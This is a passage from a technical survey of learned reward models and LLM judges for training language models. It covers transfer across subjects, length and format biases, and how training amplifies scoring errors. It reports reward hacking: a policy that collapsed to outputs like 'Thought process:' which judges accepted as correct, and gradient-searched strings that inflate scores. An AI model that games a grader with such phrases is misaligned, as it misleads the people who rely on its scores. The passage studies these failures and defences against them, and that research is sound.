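| MMLU section | One attempt | Conventional reward model | Generative reward model |
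|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Both reward models did better than a single attempt, even in abstract algebra, which is very far from grade-school arithmetic. The benefit of writing out a check grew from 0.5 points on the easiest section to 3.5 on the hardest. However, Gemma 2's earlier training probably included much harder mathematics. The result therefore shows that training a model to judge easy solutions can bring out an ability to judge harder ones, but not that it can create that ability. The team did not use the scores for reinforcement learning.

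Later evidence on ranking fits the main finding of these two studies. For example, Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision model ranked responses only somewhat worse on problems that the policy mostly failed. But they did not test a judge trained only on easy problems, so their result does not show how far such training carries over to harder ones.

### From one checkable subject to another

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two process reward models, one trained on mathematics and the other on code. Both started from Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. The table gives their results on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The reward models chose among eight programs from each of the first two policies and four from the third.

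| Policy | One attempt | Majority vote | Mathematics-trained | Code-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 14.2% | 15.6% | 22.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.8% | 28.2% | 30.3% | 29.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 36.1% | 40.1% | 41.9% | 41.9% |

The mathematics-trained model beat majority voting in 11 of 12 comparisons (three policies on each of four benchmarks). It beat the code-trained model in eight, tied in two and lost in two.

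This is strong evidence that a reward model can help in a subject its reward training did not cover. It is weaker evidence that training on mathematics prepares a reward model as well as training on code does, because label quality may have differed. The mathematics data included step labels from human annotators, while a language model labelled the code solutions. With better labels, the code-trained model might have outperformed the mathematics-trained one.

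Chen and colleagues also looked for what the two subjects had in common by comparing the patterns of gradients that responses produced in a reference model. The mathematics solutions and programs that the reward models selected were more similar to each other (30.95 on the team's scale) than unselected ones were (26.75). In one example, passages in which the policy reconsidered its earlier steps received higher scores. Reconsidering may well lead to more correct answers in both subjects. But a reward model that had only learned to reward the appearance of reconsidering would also do well on this kind of test, as long as the policy reconsidered only when it had reason to.

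In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for programs on test outcomes and used it in reinforcement learning. They first trained a policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 24,000 programming problems with reliable tests. They then paired the policy's programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs. They also added pairs in which the losing program solved a different problem. They trained the reward model, also called CodeScaler, on all these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

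CodeScaler carried over to problems without tests. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to write 20,000 new problems and trained the policy on these together with the original 24,000, using no tests. The policy averaged 39.6% on four programming benchmarks, compared with 38.6% after training with CodeScaler on the original problems alone. The gain is small, but the unchecked problems did no harm on average. CodeScaler also helped to choose among programs in languages other than Python. When it picked one of eight programs, the share of problems solved rose from 26.8% to 34.8% in Java and from 28.0% to 33.2% in C++. Most of this improvement was already present in SkyworkRM-8B, the general-purpose reward model from which CodeScaler started, which reached 32.9% in both languages.

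A judge's task is much easier if it is given the right answer. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a judge that receives the question, a reference answer and only the last line of the response, and decides whether that line matches the reference answer. They trained this 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 verdicts from the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The verdicts covered school mathematics and college examination questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics.

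The team then used the judge as the reward on two new datasets. The resulting policies answered 39.8% of questions correctly on NaturalReasoning and 44.0% on WebInstruct, compared with 29.4% and 33.9% for policies trained with a simple rule that looked for the reference answer in the response. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both supplied the judge's training labels and graded these test answers, so the gains may partly come from policies learning to produce answers that this particular model accepts as matches. Its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's on the original datasets, so this is less likely to explain the whole gap.

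Even if the result holds, it shows only that answer matching carries over to new subjects. A judge with a reference answer does not need to know whether an argument in chemistry or law is sound. Su and colleagues point out that judging without a reference is much harder, and compare it to finding the first mistake in a response. Their result therefore provides little evidence about a reward model such as AceMath-RM, which receives no reference answer.

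### Tasks with no right answer

CodeScaler appears to offer direct evidence of transfer to open-ended conversation. Zhu and colleagues compared it with SkyworkRM-8B and AceCodeRM-7B, another reward model for code, on RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher.

| Reward model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyworkRM-8B | 80.6 | 75.0 | 73.6 | 96.5 |
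| CodeScaler-8B | 83.0 | 79.9 | 76.9 | 96.4 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 66.7 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 89.9 |

The CodeScaler paper calls the rise in the chat score surprising for a model trained only on code, and concludes that learning to judge code improves judgement in general. But only the last stage of CodeScaler's training was confined to code. It started as SkyworkRM-8B, which had already learned from a large set of preferences between responses. The code training then raised its score by only 2.4 points, to 83.0.

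The small gain of 2.4 points matters because training on a narrow task could easily have damaged the model's judgement of conversation. Chat scores also rose in smaller versions, from 78.2 to 80.4 with 4 billion parameters and from 69.6 to 74.4 with 1.7 billion. These results support adding checked pairs to the training of a reward model that has already learned preferences, but they do not show that a reward model trained only on checked answers could judge conversation. AceCodeRM-7B's chat score of 66.7 is a reason to doubt that it could, although that model's different origins prevent a clean comparison.

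Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, make a stronger claim for judges that reason in writing. They first train a language model to compare responses, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and then use its judgements as the reward for training a policy, both on problems with right answers and on instructions without them. They report better results than with conventional scalar reward models, including on those instructions. They also found that training the judge on responses from the policy it would later score worked better than training it on other responses or just prompting a language model to judge.

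The judge in this method starts as a capable language model that can already compare open-ended responses reasonably well. Its advantage over a scalar reward model could come from that earlier training or from its written reasoning, so the advantage does not by itself measure transfer. Isolating transfer requires comparing two versions of the same judge, one from before its training on checkable comparisons and one from after, as the source of reward for the same open-ended task.

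Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come closer to a controlled experiment, but they address a different question. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts in each run, and varied the prompts and the reward separately. The prompts came from competition mathematics, questions on many subjects, or ordinary conversation. The reward came from either a verifier with access to a reference answer or an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model trained on preferences. The table shows the policies' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges their answers to open-ended requests against a baseline model's. The untrained policy scored 4.3%.

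| Training prompts | Verifier | Preference reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.9% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects | 35.1% | 47.8% |
| Conversation | – | 61.2% |

A policy trained only on checkable problems became much better at conversation, but not nearly as good as one trained on conversation with a preference reward model. The same pattern appeared with an 8-billion-parameter policy, where the verifier runs scored 35.6% and 32.5% and the preference run scored 63.6%. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the 4-billion-parameter policies' scores fell to 8.9% and 11.4% for the verifier runs and 21.9% for the preference run. The size of the gap therefore depends on the judge, but the preference run scored highest with both judges.

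These figures measure transfer by the *policy*. The verifier rewarded only correct answers to checkable questions, and the policy's conversation improved as a side effect. Measuring transfer by an outcome-trained reward model would require training the policy on conversation prompts with a reward model that had learned only from checked answers, which Yin and colleagues did not do.

Their results do not show that such a reward model would fail, either. When the policy was trained on mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the preference reward model raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by only 4.4 points, from 29.9% to 34.3%. Keeping that reward model but switching to conversation prompts raised the score by another 26.9 points, to 61.2%. Much of the total gain therefore comes from the change in training prompts.

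The experiment provides better evidence for transfer in the opposite direction, from preferences to checkable tasks. With mathematics prompts, the preference reward model raised accuracy on MATH500 from 71.6% to 78.8%, while the verifier raised it to 79.8%. With conversation prompts, the preference reward model raised accuracy to 79.2%. It used no reference answers in either case. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference reward model may already capture some of what makes an answer correct. That would also help explain CodeScaler's results, since CodeScaler started from a reward model in the same family.

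### What accuracy on a benchmark can show

Most of the evidence for transfer comes from tests in which the reward model chooses among existing responses. Best-of-N sampling with a modest number of samples is close to this, so a good result on similar responses is a good reason to use the reward model there. In reinforcement learning, the responses change as the policy learns what scores well. If the reward model wrongly gives a high score to one response in a thousand, its benchmark average barely changes, but the policy may learn to produce that kind of response often.

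Zhu and colleagues measured five reward models in three ways, so we can see how well one result predicts another. The best-of-8 column shows the average share of programming problems solved when the reward model chose among eight programs. The last column shows the average for Qwen3-8B-Base after training with the reward model. That average was 25.0% before training, and 37.0% after training with real tests instead.

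| Reward model | RM-Bench | Best-of-8 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler-8B | 84.1 | 44.2% | 38.6% |
| CodeScaler-4B | 82.9 | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| SkyworkRM-8B | 81.5 | 41.2% | 29.3% |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 78.8 | 38.2% | 35.4% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 72.2 | 40.5% | 33.2% |

SkyworkRM-8B scored higher than the smallest CodeScaler on the benchmark and in best-of-8 selection, but training with it produced a policy that was six points worse. It also scored nine points higher than AceCodeRM-7B on the benchmark, yet the policy trained with it was again worse. On a larger set of problems, training with SkyworkRM-8B eventually collapsed.

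Part of this difference came from how the team used the scores. The CodeScaler runs gave zero reward to code that did not parse and kept every valid program's reward above zero. With the same safeguards, the policy trained with SkyworkRM-8B averaged about 32.0%, still below the one trained with the smallest CodeScaler. CodeScaler probably also had an advantage that RM-Bench does not test for. It had learned from programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote for the same problems during an earlier training run, so it had already seen many of the mistakes this policy tends to make.

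The results with different verifiers are more extreme. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems whose answers are equations, matrices, sets and other mathematical objects. One of their verifiers was general-verifier, the small language model that accepted about half of the correct answers in Tao and colleagues' test. On 168 difficult cases, it matched human labels 82.74% of the time, compared with 95.24% for GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger language model. The policy's average score across several benchmarks rose from 13.31% to 31.80% after training with GPT-OSS-120B as verifier, but fell to 9.54% after training with general-verifier.

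The rule-based math-verify agreed with the human labels in only 5.95% of the same cases, but the policy trained with it reached 16.30%. Its low agreement is partly an artefact, because the team built the test from cases where math-verify and the language model o3 disagreed. Even so, general-verifier's 82.74% agreement did not predict that training with it would leave the policy worse than before.

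General-verifier was a harmful reward for complicated expressions but an adequate one for short, familiar answers. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same policy on competition problems with mostly numerical answers, it reached 29.93% with general-verifier and 30.45% with GPT-OSS-120B. They infer that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage, but general-verifier errs in one case out of six, which is more than slightly imperfect.

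## Which surface features are mistaken for correctness?

A reward model's scoring errors do the most harm when they are tied to features the policy can easily reproduce, such as length, layout and stock phrases. The policy can produce these in any response, whether or not the answer is correct.

### How a feature becomes spurious

A reward model can lower its training loss by giving higher scores to responses with any feature that is more common in correct responses than in incorrect ones. *RRM* (2024) gives the example of training data in which the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs. A reward model that only counted tokens would be 80% accurate on this data. It would minimize the Bradley–Terry loss by scoring the longer response ln 4, or about 1.39 points, above the shorter one. This lowers the average loss from 0.69, the value for equal scores, to 0.50.

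Checked mathematics data probably contain several surface features that correlate with correctness. A checking program marks a solution as incorrect if it cannot find a final answer, so a response that stops early or makes its answer hard to find counts as wrong regardless of its reasoning. Style also varies with ability, so if the stronger models that wrote AceMath-RM's training solutions tended to write in tidy, confident steps, that style would appear more often in correct solutions.

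These features would not help a reward model that could judge the mathematics perfectly. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows why in a simulation. People's preferences depend only on a response's content, but responses with better content tend to be longer because a hidden third factor raises both. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of the content. When fitted by regression, it gives length a weight of about 0.53, so a longer response scores higher even if its content is the same. With a noise-free measure of content, the weight would be zero. By the same logic, surface features should improve a reward model's predictions most where it is least able to check the argument, as on hard problems.

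In the simulation, length helps predict preferences, so giving it weight does no harm on data like the training data. The weight becomes harmful when a policy learns to write longer responses without improving them.

### Training on format and length alone

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested how far a policy could improve if its reward took no account of whether answers were right. They trained six language models with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One reward gave 1 to a response whose format passed an automatic check and 0 to any other. A second reward added a score for length. If *x* is the response's length as a share of the maximum allowed, that score is

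$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 - (1 - 2x)^2 & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 1 - 2(2x - 1)^2 & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The length reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. A response in the wrong format cannot earn more than 0 in total. The table compares these rewards with a check against the true answers. Each figure is the average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

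| Policy | Before training | True answers | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% |

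Rewarding format and length together produced at least 78% of the gain from rewarding correct answers in every case, and slightly more than the full gain in three. The 3.8-point lead of the format-and-length reward on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is weak evidence that this reward was better, because more than half of the lead comes from solving two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024.

The early gains came mostly from learning the format. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 85% of the improvement came in the first 15 steps, when the format-only reward worked as well as a reward based on true answers. After that, the format-only policy barely improved. In a separate measurement on MATH500, format-only training raised the share of responses in the right format from 87.3% to 96.3%, and the share of correct answers rose by a similar amount, from 61.7% to 70.1%. Some of the gain may therefore be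 answers that the policy could already find but had not presented in a form the checker could read.

Xin and colleagues conclude that training brought out knowledge the policies already had. Given 64 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 94.0% of MATH500 problems at least once before training and 94.4% after training with either true answers or format and length. On AIME 2024, though, training with true answers raised this figure from 63.3% to 73.3%, while format and length raised it only to 66.7%. The team also warns that the method would do little for a policy without strong latent ability.

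Greater length helped only up to a point. When the reward grew in proportion to length, 52.9% of responses reached the length limit by step 54 and accuracy fell sharply.

Given these results, a large early rise in accuracy during training with a learned reward model is not evidence that the reward model can recognise correct reasoning. A reward model that had learned only format and a preference for moderate length could produce the same rise.

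### Removing or changing the question

Researchers can find out what a reward model responds to by editing one thing about its input and seeing how the score changes. Xu, Dong and colleagues did this with four reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025). They removed the question, replaced it with a different one, changed its numbers, or cut part of the solution.

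Removing the question changed the scores least, substituting another question changed them more, and altering the numbers changed them most, especially on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The team measured only the size of each change, not its direction, so these results alone do not show that the scores fell when they should have.

The team also used the edited inputs for best-of-N selection. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks for three of the reward models. The Skywork model chose among 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the two Llama models chose among eight from Llama-3.2-1B.

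| Input to the reward model | Skywork process model, 1.5B | Llama outcome model, 8B | Llama process model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no selection | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Question removed | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of solution removed | 65.5% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of solution removed | 64.6% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
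| Different question | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

The two Llama models kept more than 70% of the benefit of selection when they were not shown the question. Xu and colleagues infer that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it follows from the question. This is a weakness if a policy writes a flawless solution to an easier problem than the one it was given. But a solution usually repeats the question's numbers and conditions, and a reader could find many of its mistakes without seeing the question.

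When the question was replaced with a different one, the Llama reward models chose solutions no better than a single attempt, which is further evidence that the question strongly affected how they ranked solutions.

The Llama outcome model still raised accuracy by almost eight points when it was given only the first half of each solution, before any final answer. It may have detected sound early steps or a style that tends to lead to right answers, but this test cannot distinguish the two.

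### Rewording and corrupting a solution

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, distinguished style from substance more sharply. They used GPT-4o to edit solutions in ways that should leave the score unchanged, such as rephrasing, and in ways that should lower it, such as inserting a false assumption. They then scored the originals and edited versions with two process reward models. The table gives the mean change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

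| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording moved the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. The effects of the corrupted versions varied much more. A false assumption lowered the Qwen model's score sharply in many cases but hardly at all in others, and it usually had little effect on the Skywork model's score. In some cases, it is debatable how far the score should fall. In the published example, the added sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, and the calculation then continues unchanged.

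The paper's results for the swapped question are inconsistent. According to the text, the Skywork model reliably penalises the mismatch, with a peak in the distribution of score changes at about −0.8, while the Qwen model mostly keeps its high scores. But in the appendix's summary statistics, the mean score falls more for Qwen (−0.32) than for Skywork (−0.20).

The text and the table are hard to reconcile on Skywork. With the published mean of −0.20 and standard deviation of 0.25, at most about 15% of the changes could have been −0.8 or lower, so a fall of that size cannot have been typical. The table may contain a copying error, because it gives Skywork the same mean and standard deviation for swapped questions as for removed ones. Xu and colleagues tested the same Skywork model and found that swapping the question lowered best-of-N accuracy by about two points more than removing it. This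 result gives some support to the text but does not settle how Skywork compares with Qwen.

A reward model can be insensitive to ordinary rewording and still give higher scores to particular phrases. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems, then added them to eight flawed solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The mean score from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The successful strings were mostly formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The same method raised the larger Skywork model's score only from 0.32 to 0.38 and slightly lowered Qwen's. The search used the reward model's gradients, which a policy in training does not have. However, in the same team's reinforcement-learning runs, a policy also found a style that earned higher scores.

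### Does length itself raise the score?

By contrast, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, found that a process reward model consistently gave higher scores to solution steps with added words. They lengthened individual steps by duplicating text or by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them more verbosely. These edits were designed to change length and wording but not meaning or correctness, so the result is evidence that verbosity caused the higher scores.

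The conflict with Tiwari and colleagues' results may arise because the two teams measured different things. Zheng and colleagues compared the scores of single steps, while Tiwari's team compared one score for each whole solution. For the Qwen model, that score was the solution's lowest step score, so a higher score for some other step would not have changed it. The two teams also used different language models to write the longer versions. Together, the results establish length bias in at least one process reward model, but not every such model shows it under every kind of lengthening.

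CoLD is also the name of the team's correction. It trains a second model, the bias estimator, to produce an output that tracks length, while training the process reward model so that its own output does not. If *r* is the process reward model's score, *b* the estimator's output, ℓ the step's length in tokens, and *c* and α constants, the corrected score is

$$r^* = (r - c)\,\sigma(b) - \alpha \ell$$

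The team used it to choose among 16 solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 556 to 313 tokens. With two other policies, accuracy on MATH500 rose by only 0.2 and 1.0 points.

A plain length penalty shortened the chosen solutions to 495 tokens but left accuracy at 44.8%, so token count alone had not caused the errors in the original scores. The estimator may have captured verbose phrasing, as Zheng and colleagues intended, or improved the ranking in some way unrelated to length.

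### Judges fooled with the answer in front of them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that a reference answer often doesn't protect a judge from surface features, even though the judge only has to decide whether two answers match.

Researchers discovered that a judge model was accepting generic opening phrases as correct answers when a training run collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its responses to 30,000 questions by comparing them with reference answers. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its distribution moved rapidly away from the reference model's. When the researchers gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions, its entire response was "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases, and nearly all the rest were similar openings such as "Let's solve this problem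 step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these responses as correct, although they contained no answer.

The team then tested other judges with ten inputs that contained no answer, including a blank space, punctuation marks, and the word "Solution" in four languages. Each judge received the question, the reference answer and one of these inputs. The standard prompt for general-purpose models included an instruction to reject anything unclear or incomplete. The first four numeric columns show how often each judge accepted an input on the MATH test set. The last two cover all ten inputs on five test sets, three in mathematics and two in general subjects.

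| Judge | Blank space | ":" | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | Average, all tests | Highest, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 92.4% | 91.7% | 88.7% | 70.0% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 70.0% | 86.6% | 87.8% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 10.0% | 22.3% | 42.6% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 49.4% | 43.4% | 38.6% | 35.9% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
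| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 27.0% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.7% | 53.6% | 23.8% | 44.5% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 66.8% | 8.3% | 55.2% | 3.0% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 8.5% | 6.4% | 10.8% | 15.2% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Su and colleagues' judge | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

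General-verifier accepted only 9.7% of the inputs overall, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the AIME problems. A low average doesn't rule out a severe weakness, because a policy needs to find only one such input during training to exploit the verifier. This weakness may have contributed to the damage general-verifier did when used as a reward in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment.

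These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Among the models tested, though, greater capability did not reliably prevent false positives. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had low false-positive rates and agreed well with GPT-4o's verdicts, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted empty responses more often.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large models tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response they are grading. Tests with the question removed from the prompt support this explanation. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so solving the question cannot be the whole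 explanation. Removing the question is also less practical there, because a judge often needs it to tell whether two long answers agree.

Asking the judge to reason in writing and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's false-positive rate on the multi-subject test set from 51.4% to 5.3%. The same measures raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

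Blocking a list of known phrases would not solve the problem, because phrases with similar meanings can also pass as correct. A search of 1.5 million sentences and words for entries similar in meaning to the original inputs turned up "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o marked correct on 50.0% of GSM8K problems.

To fix this, the team trained judges on examples of empty responses. They added 20,000 new examples to the 160,000 verdicts that Su and colleagues had used to train their judge. For each new example, the team had GPT-4o-mini write a solution, kept only the first sentence, which typically announces what the solution will do, and labelled it incorrect. None of the ten test inputs appeared among the new examples. The resulting judges, called Master-RM, almost never accepted an empty response. The smaller one also agreed with human verdicts on ordinary responses as closely as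 GPT-4o did (both had a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Most of the improvement over an untrained judge came from training on the original verdicts, not from the new examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model for the smaller Master-RM, accepted 12.6% of the empty responses on average. Su and colleagues' judge, trained from the same model on the original verdicts alone, accepted 1.1%, and adding the new examples lowered this to 0.1%. The new examples made the most difference in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. These figures cover only empty openings and punctuation. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether phrases that normally come later in a solution, such as those announcing a check of the work, could also fool a judge.

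### Why scores built from token probabilities depend on wording

The design of a reward model also affects how much it relies on particular words. AceMath-RM, whose added linear layer turns an internal representation into a score, is an *explicit* reward model. An *implicit* reward model has no such layer. Its score compares the probability that a trained language model π assigns to the response with the probability that a reference model assigns to it:

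$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and use the same data and Bradley–Terry loss, but implicit ones often rank unfamiliar responses less accurately. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

Their analysis assumes that the internal representations, written *h*, stay fixed during training. Suppose one training step uses a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻ to a prompt *x*. In an explicit reward model, the score of another response ȳ to a prompt x̄ then changes by

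$$\Delta r(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \big\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and *g* is a positive number. The score rises if the representation of ȳ is more closely aligned with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. The words in ȳ matter only through the representation, and language models tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings.

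In an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. The simplest case is a response of one token. A language model computes token probabilities with a matrix that has one row for each token. The loss compares *y*⁺ with *y*⁻, and the terms for all other tokens cancel, so training changes only the rows for those two tokens. The rows for tokens that never appear in the training data don't change, so two such tokens keep equal scores however long training lasts, and the model ranks them no better than chance. With longer responses, training can lower the score of a response that means the same as the preferred one but uses different words.

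Razin and colleagues tested this with statements that a language model could agree or disagree with. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing, then paraphrased all eight responses. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit models had ranked every pair correctly in the original wording, but ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, far worse than guessing.

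They then trained both kinds on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the reward models ranked the better response higher.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics from RewardBench, worded differently | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Conversation and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

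On familiar data, the two designs were equally accurate, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the difference. Explicit models were not better in every unfamiliar setting. When the team trained on general conversation instead, implicit models scored 72.0% on mathematics and code, compared with 62.1% for explicit models.

The last row of the table is also direct evidence about transfer. Reward models trained only on mathematical solutions ranked responses in conversation and code no better than chance, even though they started from language models trained to follow instructions. This fits the view that CodeScaler learned to judge conversation from its earlier training on preferences.

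Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models can recognise correct responses without being able to write them, which contradicts an older explanation for these models' weakness. They tested the models on routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are much harder to find than to check. The models identified valid routes with 99.3% accuracy but generated none.

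### Causes and correlates

Controlled edits have shown that some surface features directly raise scores. A process reward model gave higher scores to more verbose text, and the small Skywork model gave higher scores to strings with many connecting words. Many judges gave a positive verdict to a response containing only an opening phrase or a punctuation mark. With implicit reward models, rewording alone could reverse a ranking.

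The evidence that reward models mistake tidy layout and displays of self-checking for correctness is only correlational. Xin and colleagues found that rewarding format made their policies more accurate, but this links format to correct answers and doesn't show how a trained reward model scores layout. They also found that words such as "wait", "verify" and "however" became more common as accuracy rose, particularly on hard problems, but they saw policies switch repeatedly between approaches and fail. In Chen and colleagues' example, passages of reconsideration scored higher, but this is also only a correlation. Adding such phrases to a finished solution without changing its mathematics would show whether the words alone raise the score.

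## How does training find and amplify an error in the scores?

A policy can exploit a reward model without intending to cheat. Its responses vary in length, layout and wording, and the reward model scores some of them too high. Training makes those responses more likely, just as it would if the scores were correct, so they then receive more of the reinforcement.

Group-relative training can reinforce only what the policy samples, so an error may have little effect at first and then spread quickly. If 1% of responses share a habit that the reward model scores too highly, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one such response. If the habit spreads to 20% of responses, 83% of groups do. When nearly every response has the habit, they all receive the same bonus and subtracting the group mean cancels it, so training stops reinforcing the habit but doesn't remove it.

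### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of weight β, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The sum is the KL divergence of π from the reference model. As given earlier, the best policy is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, which is each response's reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled.

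The short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the objective as

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the one best policy. It has the form physicists call the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered results that control theorists already had.

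If one response scores *d* points above another, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{d/\beta}$, whether or not the higher score is deserved. A gap of 0.4 points multiplies the odds by 1.5 when β is 1 and by 55 when β is 0.1.

### One reward model, four kinds of response

Suppose a policy's responses to a problem are correct or wrong, and plain or padded with extra words. The reference model's responses are 40% correct and plain, 10% correct and padded, 40% wrong and plain, and 10% wrong and padded. The reward model gives these four types scores of 1.0, 1.3, 0 and 1.4. It distinguishes right from wrong well in plain responses but scores padded wrong ones far too high. The table shows the best policy for several values of β, and its last column shows how well the scores rank that policy's responses.

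| β | Correct-plain | Correct-padded | Wrong-plain | Wrong-padded | Accuracy | Average score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 48.1% | 16.2% | 17.7% | 17.9% | 64% | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 46.6% | 21.2% | 6.3% | 25.9% | 68% | 1.10 | 0.20 |
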